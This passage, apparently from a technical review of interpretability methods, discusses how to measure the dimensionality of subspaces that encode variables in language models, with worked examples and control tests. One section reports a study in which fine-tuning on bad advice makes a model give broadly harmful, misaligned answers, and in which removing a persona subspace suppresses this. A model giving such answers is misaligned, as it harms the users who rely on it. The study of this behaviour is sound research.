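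Discarding a third or two thirds of monkey H's neurons left the dimensionality about the same, but analyzing only shorter parts of the reach lowered it. A more complex task could therefore have produced higher-dimensional data, but recording more neurons would not have.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the activity is as high-dimensional as the task and the activity's smoothness allow. That is a generous description of monkey G, whose measured value is 53% of the limit. The limit also depends on the neural activity as well as the task, because τ and Δ come from that activity. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Surya Ganguli, who helped develop the theory, attributes dimensionality to both the task's complexity and how the brain encodes the task.

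The theory suggests recording more neurons if the measured dimensionality is close to the number of neurons, and using a richer task if it is close to the task limit. Only a dimensionality far below both points to a constraint in the circuit itself. Researchers can record every coordinate in a language model, so the number of neurons rarely limits the measurement, but the number of values and templates in the prompts still can. The small-sample correction by Chun and colleagues doesn't remove this limit, because it estimates what the participation ratio would be with unlimited prompts from the same distribution. If that distribution contains only two names, sampling more prompts won't add others.

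### Two values need only one direction

In the four-value model, no single direction succeeds on more than half of the 12 swaps. If the test set contains only east and west, the direction at 10° succeeds on both remaining swaps, even though the model and the direction have not changed.

| Values in the test set | Swaps | Successes for the best single direction | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| East and west | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
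| East, north and west | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| East, north, west and south | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 90%, the sufficient rank is one for the first test set and two for the others. With a threshold of 60%, it is one for the first two test sets.

The scoring rule can make the two-value test even easier to pass. Tanyel and Ayvaz count a swap as successful if the model prefers the source's answer to the base's, regardless of other answers. In the four-value model, a swap from east to west makes west score higher than east if the copied direction is within 45° of the east–west axis, as half of the directions in the plane are. West scores higher than all three other values only if the direction is within 22.5° of that axis, which reduces the share to a quarter.

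One direction is enough to distinmguish any two values in a fixed context. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that if every pair moves the activation along the same line, copying the component along that line is identical to patching the whole state, whatever loss the search used. So wherever whole-state patching works, a test with two values and one template must find a sufficient rank of one, even if the model spreads twenty values over nineteen dimensions.

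### One pair of names or twenty

Tanyel and Ayvaz's results on indirect object identification show how much the choice of prompts matters in real models. They ran the task with one fixed pair of names and with twenty names, using published templates and a sentence frame of their own. They tested 27 combinations of model and template type with each set of names.

With one pair of names, the effect of a single direction trained with cross-entropy at the readout exceeded the total effect in all 27 combinations. The median was 1.80 times the total effect for one template type and 1.82 times for the other. With twenty names, the median effect of a single direction in each model was only 0.15 to 0.23 times the total effect. At rank 16, the trained subspaces exceeded the total effect in every combination, with medians between 1.13 and 1.60 times the total effect.

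Even the best single direction fell short of the total effect, so the choice of loss doesn't explain the low score at rank one. A single direction trained with squared error was about 80% away from the total effect.

Suppose each of v names has its own orthogonal direction, and the activation and the readout use the same directions. For a swap between two names, w and Δ then both equal the source name's direction minus the base name's. The matrix M, averaged over all pairs, has v − 1 equal positive eigenvalues, so k dimensions produce at most k/(v − 1) of the whole-state effect. With two names, one dimension can produce the whole effect. With twenty names, one dimension can produce about 5% of it, and sixteen can produce about 84%.

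The measured effects are higher than that at both ranks. Real name vectors aren't orthogonal and equally important, and cross-entropy favours directions that overshoot. The overshoot also means that sixteen is not an estimate of the sufficient rank. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested ranks 1, 2, 4, 16, 19 and 64 but none between 4 and 16, so some rank in that gap may already reach the total effect.

The naming task probably needs a higher rank because the model has to distinguish twenty values. Having many possible answers isn't enough to raise the rank. The answers also varied in 21 other tasks per model, but raising the rank from 1 to 16 changed the median effect of trained subspaces by no more than 0.02 times the total effect. These include agreement tasks with several verbs, where the variable is still just singular or plural.

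The measured rank also depends on which variable the researcher studies. In the GPT-2 experiments by Makelov and colleagues, one direction in the middle of the network could switch the answer by changing a signal about the repeated name's position, which had only two values. The readout must favour a particular name, so it can need many more dimensions for the same task.

### Eleven languages, at most ten dimensions

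Averaging can limit the measured rank even with thousands of prompts. *Beyond Accuracy* estimates subspaces for the language of a mathematics problem, using 7,500 problems in eleven languages. One method averages all activations in each language and finds directions that distinguish the averages. With eleven languages it can find at most ten directions, and with only English and French it would find one.

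A second method keeps the problems separate by subtracting each problem's average over its translations and then applying principal component analysis to what remains. This allows a change of language to move the activation differently for different problems. On held-out problems at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, ten of these components captured 47.9% of the squared differences between translations. A hundred captured 74.0%, compared with 2.8% for a random subspace of the same size, so the limit of ten comes from averaging over problems.

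Translating a problem changes its tokens and wording as well as its language, and possibly how the model represents the mathematics. The result therefore doesn't show that the model uses a hundred dimensions for language, so the paper calls it "language-associated variation."

Removing the estimated subspaces didn't remove information about language either. The researchers fitted the subspaces on one set of problems, removed them from activations on another, and trained new linear classifiers to identify the language from what remained. Accuracy stayed above 99.7% at every rank tested. One likely reason is that the languages' average activations on the second set also differ along directions missing from the first set.

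### Why erasing one direction says little about rank

When a variable has two values, the average activations for those values differ along only one line. Removing that line from every activation makes the averages equal, so no coordinate covaries with the label. A linear classifier fitted by least squares can then do no better than a constant guess, however many dimensions the model uses for the variable.

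For example, suppose a small model uses its first coordinate to store whether an affirmative statement is true, and its second to store whether a negated statement is true. It reads only the coordinate that matches the type of statement.

| Statement | Activation | After removing (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
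| Negated, true | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Negated, false | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The average true activation is (0.5, 0.5) and the average false one is (−0.5, −0.5), so the direction to remove is (0.71, 0.71). Once this direction is gone, true and false statements occupy the same two points, and a classifier that doesn't know the type of statement does no better than chance. Within each type, a classifier can still separate true from false perfectly, but the direction from false to true in one type is the opposite of that in the other.

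An interchange would show that this model needs two dimensions. Copying the component along a direction at angle θ from a false statement to a true one of the same type changes the relevant coordinate from 1 to −cos 2θ for affirmative statements and to cos 2θ for negated ones. These values can't both be negative, so no single direction works for both types. If the test contained only affirmative statements, one direction would be enough.

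For this reason, Cho and colleagues count dimensions with their rank sweep instead of their erasure experiment. But the sweep used correct and incorrect answers to one set of questions, and they left negation for others to study.

### Adding negated statements

Real models resemble this small model of truth. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why classifiers trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", often fail on negated ones. They approximated the activation for a statement on topic i as

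h ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ_i is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Moving along t_G leads from false to true whether or not a statement is negated. Moving along t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but with negated ones it leads from true to false. Affirmative statements alone reveal only the sum t_G + t_P, so truth appears to have one dimension. Adding negated statements also reveals t_G − t_P.

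"Truth is Universal" measured how many dimensions truth-related variation occupies, using statements on six topics at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To isolate that variation, it subtracted each topic's average activation and then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately. With only affirmative statements, the first principal component explained about 60% of the remaining variance, and the others explained much less. With affirmative and negated statements, there were two prominent components, which together explained more than 60%. These closely matched the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. The paper found a similar plane in several other models.

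Within a topic, the centred averages for true and false statements are exact opposites, so six topics allow up to six dimensions for one type of statement and twelve for two. The observed counts of one and two are far lower, which suggests that truth shifts the activation in a similar way across these topics. But if the shift is the same for every topic, one type of statement can give only one dimension, and adding more topics would not have revealed the second.

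Bürger and colleagues then added statements joined by "and" or "or" and German translations of both original types. Even if each type's shift were identical across topics, six types of statement could have produced up to six dimensions, but no third component became prominent. Smaller effects still seemed to be present. After they removed the plane, a classifier trained on statements about cities failed on other topics, but adding "and" statements to its training data restored its success on "and" and "or" statements about those topics. They therefore describe the subspace as *at least* two-dimensional and leave open whether other types of statement might add dimensions.

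Their two dimensions also don't establish a sufficient rank, because they didn't copy the plane between runs. One well-chosen direction is enough for decoding, since t_G alone separated true from false statements of both types with an AUC of 0.98.

Changes in wording can't fully explain why such directions generalise. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the text alone, using statements about cities and their negations. These classifiers scored 50%, which is chance, on negated statements about Spanish translations. Published classifiers that used activations from Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B scored 96% and 99% on the same transfer. Some other transfers showed a different pattern, so the text-only control has to be run separately for each one.

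### Two datasets that each look low-rank

A collection of datasets may need a higher rank than any single dataset in it. Cho and colleagues found that a few dimensions were enough to detect correct answers within each of four question-answering datasets. With a separate eight-dimensional projection for each dataset, AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 across eight models. But a classifier trained only on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three.

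The TruthfulQA classifier did worse on HaluEval, whose examples contain a question, a passage and an answer. It scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so it tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. A classifier trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. The directions for the two datasets were about 85° apart, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. If the model's output depended on both directions, copying the component along the TruthfulQA direction would transfer only 0.08², or 0.6%, of a change along the HaluEval direction.

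*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Most pairs of truthfulness classifiers had a cosine below 0.5, and transfer worked only between aligned classifiers. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, so "near-orthogonal" is too strong a description of these directions.

A low cosine between two classifiers' weights can also exaggerate how much the classifiers differ. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, x with variance 100 and y with variance 1. The classifiers x + y and x − y have orthogonal weights, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because both depend mostly on x. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore weights the cosine by the covariance of the activations. The weighted cosine predicted transfer between datasets almost perfectly, while the ordinary cosine had a correlation of only 0.59 with transfer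 in earlier work that the paper cites.

The cosine of 0.08 is thus weak evidence by itself that correctness needs two dimensions. The below-chance transfer is stronger evidence that the two classifiers measure different things. One of them might measure a difference in style between HaluEval's correct and incorrect answers, which a text-only classifier like the one in *How High Is 0.6?* could test for.

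Training a classifier on several datasets together raised the average AUC on new datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models. This doesn't prove that the datasets share a single causal direction, because the classifier can combine several directions that the model uses separately. In the small model of truth, for example, the direction (0.71, 0.71) identifies true statements of both types, but copying the component along it doesn't reliably change the model's output for either type.

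### Increasing values, templates and domains separately

A more informative experiment repeats the rank sweep on progressively larger test sets, changing one factor at a time. The researcher first varies the number of values, finding the sufficient rank for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 names while keeping the site and template fixed. Suppose this gave the following results for two models.

| Names | Limit, v − 1 | Sufficient rank, model A | Sufficient rank, model B |
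|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 16 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 32 | 31 | 27 | 4 |

A study with only two or four names would find no difference between the models. With more names, the measured rank levels off at four for model B but is still close to the limit for model A, so the test set for model A may still be too small.

The score for whole-state patching has to be measured again whenever the number of names changes. The training set has to grow with the number of names, because otherwise each name appears less often and a poorer search could be mistaken for a higher rank. The set of competing answers should stay fixed, since adding competitors makes each swap harder. The tested ranks must be close together, since a jump from 4 to 16 would miss a plateau at 7.

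Adding templates tests whether they interact with the variable. In the earlier example with five names and four templates, the limit for swapping names stays at four dimensions if the effects of name and template add, but rises to 16 if they interact. Tanyel and Ayvaz's transfer tests suggest that templates can matter. When tested on other templates, a single direction trained on a movie-review template had a median effect of 0.83 times the total effect. When the training and test templates matched, the median over the sentiment tasks was 3.35. The median was 0.45 on new grammatical constructions and 1.61 on familiar ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't train one subspace on all the templates together, so a different single direction might still work for all of them.

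Tang and colleagues' 98% rank was stable when they varied the number of examples in each prompt. The relations in those examples stayed the same, so this doesn't test whether more varied relations would change the rank.

When prompts come from several domains, such as separate question-answering datasets, it helps to run the sweep on each domain alone and then on all of them together. If two domains each need one dimension and the combined set also needs one, they can share a direction. If the combined set needs two, the search found no single direction that works for both. Testing each domain's subspace on the other domain then shows whether transfer fails both ways or only one way.

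A plateau in the measured rank applies only to the kinds of variation in the experiment. In the truth experiments, the rank stayed at one across six topics but rose to two when negated statements were added. A plateau across names can't rule out a similar increase with a new language or sentence structure. It also doesn't rule out the misleading directions from the previous section, which can work on new names too.

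The measured rank can be higher on a broader test set without the model using more dimensions at once. In the small model of truth, the sufficient rank is two for a mixture of affirmative and negated statements, but the output for any one statement depends on a single coordinate.

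## Control tests, applied to how models keep track of entities

To answer questions about a text, a language model has to track which attribute belongs to which entity. Researchers call this entity binding. In two studies, one group claims that models do this with just a few dimensions. Their experiments include only some of the controls this claim needs.

### Which box holds the coffee?

A typical prompt puts the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M, the map in Box H and four more objects in four more boxes. It ends with "Box Z contains the", and the model should answer "coffee".

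Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, asked whether Llama2-7B uses the boxes' order of appearance to find the answer. They recorded its activations at the box's letter in the final question across 1,000 prompts, then applied principal component analysis to them. At layer 8, the box's place in the list increased along the first principal component.

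They then edited the activation for the first box along this direction. With P for the two leading directions, the edited activation is

h + αP(Pᵀh + βv),

where v is a step along the first direction, β is the number of steps and α is a strength. In one example, the answers changed as follows.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places later | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
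| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

Across all the prompts, each object's logit peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place. Dai and colleagues found the same pattern with five other templates, including one about people selling things, and in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a version of Llama2-7B fine-tuned on code.

Seven places could have needed up to six dimensions, so the number of values in the prompts doesn't explain why one direction moves the answer through most of the list. But the edit uses a formula to change the coordinate, whereas an interchange would swap in the coordinate from another prompt. With α = 3 and v = 2.5, the formula multiplies the existing coordinate by four and adds 7.5 per step, which may produce activations that no prompt would. A gentler edit, which added 1.25 times the average difference between two places,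 had a similar effect. Neither experiment compared different ranks, so neither establishes a sufficient rank.

Later boxes also appear at later token positions, so the direction might have tracked position instead of order. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding filler words before the list, which shifts every position but keeps the order. The coordinate along the direction had almost no correlation with the filler's length. They also inserted a run of "ah" tokens after the first pair. If one step along the direction had meant a fixed number of tokens, that step would have landed among the "ah" tokens, but the answers changed much as before.

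### Three entities and four relations

The second study, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), uses texts in which each entity has several attributes. In one example, a boot is made in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India, and a radio and a chair have four countries each. Each of the 12 attributes is labeled with an entity index from 1 to 3 and a relation index from 1 to 4, so "Jordan" has entity index 1 and relation index 2. The study used 1,000 short stories in each of five domains and tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which both have 4,096-dimensional activations.

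They projected the attribute tokens' activations onto a growing number of components and fitted a regression to predict the two indices. The components came from principal component analysis, partial least squares or independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent directions. They scored each fit by R², the share of the indices' variation that the regression explains, and repeated the procedure with random indices as a baseline.

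With partial least squares at layer 15, the fit was nearly perfect and levelled off at about two to five components. In another test, with 13 arrangements of entities and relations, R² was about 0.95. The other experiments used various numbers of dimensions.

| Experiment | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Decoding curve levels off | 2–5 |
| Map of the answers across the subspace | 2 |
| Comparing relations with similar meanings | 4 |
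| Changing one index by steering | 5 |
| Decoding across domains and altered texts | 15 |

The decoding curve is weaker evidence for a low rank than it looks. A linear regression on the whole activation h predicts the entity index from w₁ᵀh and the relation index from w₂ᵀh, so the two directions w₁ and w₂ decode the indices as well as all 4,096 dimensions do, however the model stores them. Partial least squares may need a few more components only because it doesn't find those two directions immediately.

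The upper figure of five also equals a limit set by the texts. As with names and templates, the 12 average activations can span at most 2 + 3 = 5 dimensions if the effects of entity and relation add, and at most 11 if they interact.

The interventions are more informative. Dai and colleagues asked the model questions of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is the city Sean lives in and the answer is the city Jose lives in. They edited an attribute's activation towards each of 10,000 points in the plane of the first two components and recorded that attribute's logit. The plane divided into regions, one for each pair of indices, and an attribute's logit was highest near the middle of its own region. (The appendix gives the strength of the edit as −0.4, which in the printed formula moves the activation away from the target, so the exact edit is unclear.)

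In some domains, a few of the 12 regions were missing. The logit curves of several attributes overlapped there, and Dai and colleagues conclude that two dimensions can't separate every pair. Steering in five dimensions lowered the original answer's logit and raised the expected answer's in all five domains and both models. The researchers don't report how often the answer changed, and they don't repeat the steering at other ranks.

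### Random subspaces of equal rank

Whole-state patching and an untrained model are useful references for any of these interventions. The most common further control replaces the subspace with a random one of the same rank, to rule out that the editing procedure changes the answer regardless of which directions it edits. If the model really uses a low-rank code, editing the chosen subspace should have a large effect and editing the random one almost none.

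The box study doesn't report this control, but the 2026 study does. Dai and colleagues computed each activation's coordinates in the index subspace and added a multiple of them back along the same directions. Accuracy fell sharply as the multiple grew. When they added the same multiples along random directions instead, accuracy hardly changed. This design makes the two edits about equally large, provided the two projection matrices have the same scale.

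A large enough edit in any direction might disrupt the answer. *Context Is King* (2026) checked this in a related experiment that replaced one entity's activation with another's. The other entity's activation changed the answer every time, while a random vector of the same length did so in 14% of cases, which was the chance level.

A random subspace is still an easy control to beat. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) explains why, using an example from outside entity tracking. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area can make it give harmful answers in others. Nadaf identified a subspace for the kind of speaker the model portrays, with at most four dimensions at each of three layers. Removing it from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during such fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random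 subspace of equal rank left it at 27.5%.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because a random subspace of that size contains on average only 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. As Nadaf points out, the comparison therefore can't be used to tell whether the result depends on this direction in particular or just on using a direction that the model uses a lot. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace and used it in all three training runs, so the variation between runs doesn't measure how much the result would vary with other random subspaces.

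Extra random draws take little compute for most interventions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors of matched length and found that its main standardised effect varied only between 4.84 and 5.06. But more draws don't make the average result less predictable. In the gradient approximation, the effect of swapping a random subspace, averaged over draws, is k/d times the whole-state effect. For five dimensions out of 4,096, this is 0.12% for any model and variable. The control is therefore mainly useful for detecting problems in the procedure, as with the high random score in the colour experiment by Steele and colleagues.

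### Random subspaces of equal variance

A stricter control uses directions along which the activations vary as much as they do in the chosen subspace. It rules out the possibility that any heavily used subspace would have the same effect. If base and source are independent draws with covariance matrix S, the average squared length of the swapped part is

E‖Pᵀ(h_s − h_b)‖² = 2 tr(PᵀSP),

which is twice the variance inside the subspace. Matching the variance therefore also matches the average size of a swap. A real low-rank code predicts that the chosen subspace still has a much larger effect on the variable.

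*RigidBench* (2026) describes a version of the control test for removal experiments, applied to a subspace for the position of objects in a video model. Suppose the covariance matrix of the activations has eigenvalues of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the subspace under test has a variance of 2. Removing the first principal component would remove a variance of 6, which is too much. Multiplying its coordinate by 1 − α instead removes a variance of α(2 − α) × 6, which equals 2 when α is about 0.18.

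In the video model, removing a random subspace of equal rank raised the loss by 0.012. Removing an unrelated but well-used subspace of equal variance raised it by 0.023, about twice as much, which makes this the stricter control. Removing the position subspace raised the loss more than either control on all 100 clips tested, which came from the training set.

Neither study of entity binding ran this control, and neither did Nadaf. It would be awkward to run in the box study, because the ordering direction is the first principal component and no other single direction has as much variance. After removing the ordering direction, the control would need to use several of the remaining directions or a larger movement along one of them.

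Comparing the effects of two proposed subspaces also requires putting the edits on a common scale. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026), the coordinates had a standard deviation of 7.24 in one subspace and 0.84 in another. The study scaled each edit by the spread of its own subspace, so the edits differed in length but each was a typical size for its subspace.

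### Shuffled and reordered labels

Shuffling the labels tests whether the search can fit any labels it is given. If the model encodes the index, a regression should predict the true labels well on new texts and shuffled labels poorly. Likewise, a trained interchange should score near its minimum when the predicted outputs are shuffled before training. Dai and colleagues (2026) ran this control for decoding but describe no equivalent for their interventions, and the box study has no shuffled baseline.

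Even if projections predict the true indices much better than random ones, they could be relying only on token position, because random indices are unrelated to position too. In 2026, Dai and colleagues therefore also removed some attributes, or changed the order of the second and third entities' attributes, while keeping the original indices. Projections fitted to the altered texts predicted the indices in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8, and projections fitted to the original texts also predicted the indices in the altered ones.

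Changing the labels in the same way in every text can reveal more about rank. Dai and colleagues replaced the indices 1, 2, 3 and 4 with increasing sequences such as 1, 3, 9 and 27. Partial least squares predicted the new labels only slightly less well, and Dai and colleagues concluded that the activations preserve the order of the indices. However, a model that gives each index its own direction would also pass this test, because a linear readout could then assign any number to any index.

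Labeling the four relations 2, 4, 1 and 3 would distinguish between relations that lie at equal distances along one line and relations that each have their own direction. In the first case R² is zero, because these labels have no correlation with position on the line, while in the second it can reach 1. Success with the labels 1, 3, 9 and 27 is much less informative, because the line already gives an R² of 0.84 for them.

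### Swapping everything except the subspace

An interchange shows that a subspace can carry the variable to the output, but the rest of the activation might be able to do so as well. To find out, one can copy that rest and keep the base's value inside the subspace:

h_b + (I − PPᵀ)(h_s − h_b).

*In-Context Algebra* (2025) defines its edit as the sum of the source run's component inside the subspace and the base run's component outside it, so the complement swap only requires exchanging the two runs' roles. If the activation at that site affects the answer only through the subspace, this swap should leave the base run's answer unchanged.

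Redundancy can make both swaps succeed. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no variable twice, as +1 or −1 in each of two coordinates, and its answer follows the sign of their sum.

| Base | Source | First coordinate copied | Everything else copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), corrupted prompt | (1, 1), yes | (1, 0), yes | (0, 1), yes |
| (−1, −1), no | (1, 1), yes | (1, −1), tie | (−1, 1), tie |

When the base prompt is corrupted and contains no information, either copy is enough to restore the answer. One dimension is sufficient, but its complement is too, so deleting the first coordinate from the source leaves the answer unchanged. This redundancy is easier to see in the second row, because the remaining copy opposes the edit.

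At the readout, the IIA scores for a subspace and its complement can add up to at most 1 if the test set contains every pair of runs in both orders, with different answers. This is because copying the subspace from run A into run B gives the same activation as copying the complement from B into A. The output there depends only on this activation, so it can't match both A's answer and B's answer. Earlier in the network, the other tokens still differ between the two runs, so the sum can be larger.

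The control is therefore most important for experiments that restore a corrupted prompt. Tang and colleagues ran it for in-context learning. The complement restored nothing in one experiment but raised accuracy considerably in another.

Neither binding study ran this test. The 2026 perturbation experiment can't replace it, because pushing the coordinates to wrong values can override a second copy of the index, so the result doesn't rule out such a copy. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that models may bind entities in other ways, and cite earlier evidence of a mixture of positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

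The persona study shows how far sufficiency and necessity can differ. When Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction to a model that had never been fine-tuned, misaligned answers rose to 45.4%. But removing the subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated answers only lowered the rate from 27.9% to 17.7%. The remaining misalignment may arise through other routes, or removing the subspace during generation may be less effective than removing it during training. Nadaf's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

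### New values and new templates

Testing a subspace on new names and wordings can show whether it fits only its training prompts. A real low-rank code for order should work on them without refitting. The box study drew its names and objects at random from pools of 523 and 224 words, so the direction can't just identify particular words. But the study estimated a separate subspace for each relation, so success in several templates doesn't show that the templates share one.

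The later study did apply projections from one domain to another. R² varied across domains, and Dai and colleagues reject the idea that one subspace works unchanged in every domain. The fit improved when they first shifted the new domain's activations, which they take as evidence that the domains share a consistent structure.

This shift partly reveals the indices because Dai and colleagues computed it separately for each pair of indices, as the difference between the pair's average activations in the two domains. Adding it makes the averages identical, even if the new domain's activations contained no information about the indices. When they tested the shift alone, it sometimes predicted the indices better than the unshifted activations did, so they accept that it may contain index information. A single shift for all 12 pairs would be a fairer test.

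The count again depends on the prompts. In some arrangements of the simplest texts, each relation appeared with only one entity, so the relation index alone identified the attribute, and one component gave a high R². A projection fitted to these texts transferred poorly to richer ones, where both the entity and relation indices matter. On Re-DocRED, a dataset of real documents, decoding also worked better for documents that resembled the training set.

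### Agreement between training seeds

If several training runs reach the same score, they may have found the same subspace or several unrelated ones. Principal angles measure the difference. Let P and Q be the two subspaces' matrices, each with k orthonormal columns, and let σ₁, …, σ_k be the singular values of PᵀQ. The angles are

θᵢ = arccos σᵢ.

*Improved Analysis of the Accelerated Noisy Power Method* (2026) notes that the largest principal angle between two subspaces is zero only if they coincide. The average of cos²θᵢ over the principal angles θᵢ summarizes the overlap in one number. It is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for orthogonal ones and, on average, k/d for random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. Nadaf used this measure to compare persona subspaces from four domains, including medicine and code. The average was 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces.

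Random subspaces are a lenient baseline here too. If the activations vary mostly within 50 dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between two unrelated five-dimensional subspaces within those dimensions average about 10%, compared with 0.1% for random subspaces of the full space. But when the data are noisy and the space is high-dimensional, a large angle doesn't always mean that two subspaces disagree. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) therefore compares each angle with a low percentile of the angles between a fixed subspace and random directions.

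Repeating the comparison at several ranks can check the dimension. In the four-value model with many irrelevant coordinates added, training at rank one might find the east–west axis with one seed and the north–south axis with another. Both axes succeed on six swaps, although they are 90° apart. At rank two, both seeds find the same plane. At rank three, their subspaces share that plane but can include different irrelevant directions. If the code is two-dimensional and training succeeds, there should therefore be two small angles between the seeds' subspaces at every rank from two upwards.

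For subspaces with different ranks k and l, *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses the overlap

2‖PᵀQ‖² / (k + l),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The study compared all 45 pairs from ten seeds. A line that lies inside a plane scores only 2/3, so a value below 1 can reflect a difference in rank instead of direction.

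Agreement between training runs rules out an accident of one run, but every run could still find the same misleading direction. Neither binding study reports principal angles. Both estimate their subspaces by methods that don't depend on a training seed in the way DAS does, so the equivalent check would be to fit the subspaces on separate samples of prompts and compare the results. In the box study, principal component analysis and independent component analysis gave similar arrangements of the boxes and similar steering results.

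### Which test separates which explanations

| Observation | Competing explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A few components decode both indices | One line per index, or a separate direction for each value | Relabel the values as 2, 4, 1, 3 in every text |
| The chosen subspace has a larger effect than a random one | It carries the index, or the model uses it heavily for many things | Several random subspaces of equal variance |
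| The regression fits true labels but not random ones | Order, or token position | Add filler words or interjections |
| Copying the subspace restores a corrupted prompt | The only route, or one of several copies | Copy everything except the subspace |
| A projection works in a new domain after a shift | A shared code, or labels contained in the shift | Use one shift for all index pairs |
| Seeds reach equal scores with different subspaces | A rank that is too low, or several separate solutions | Count the small principal angles at higher ranks |
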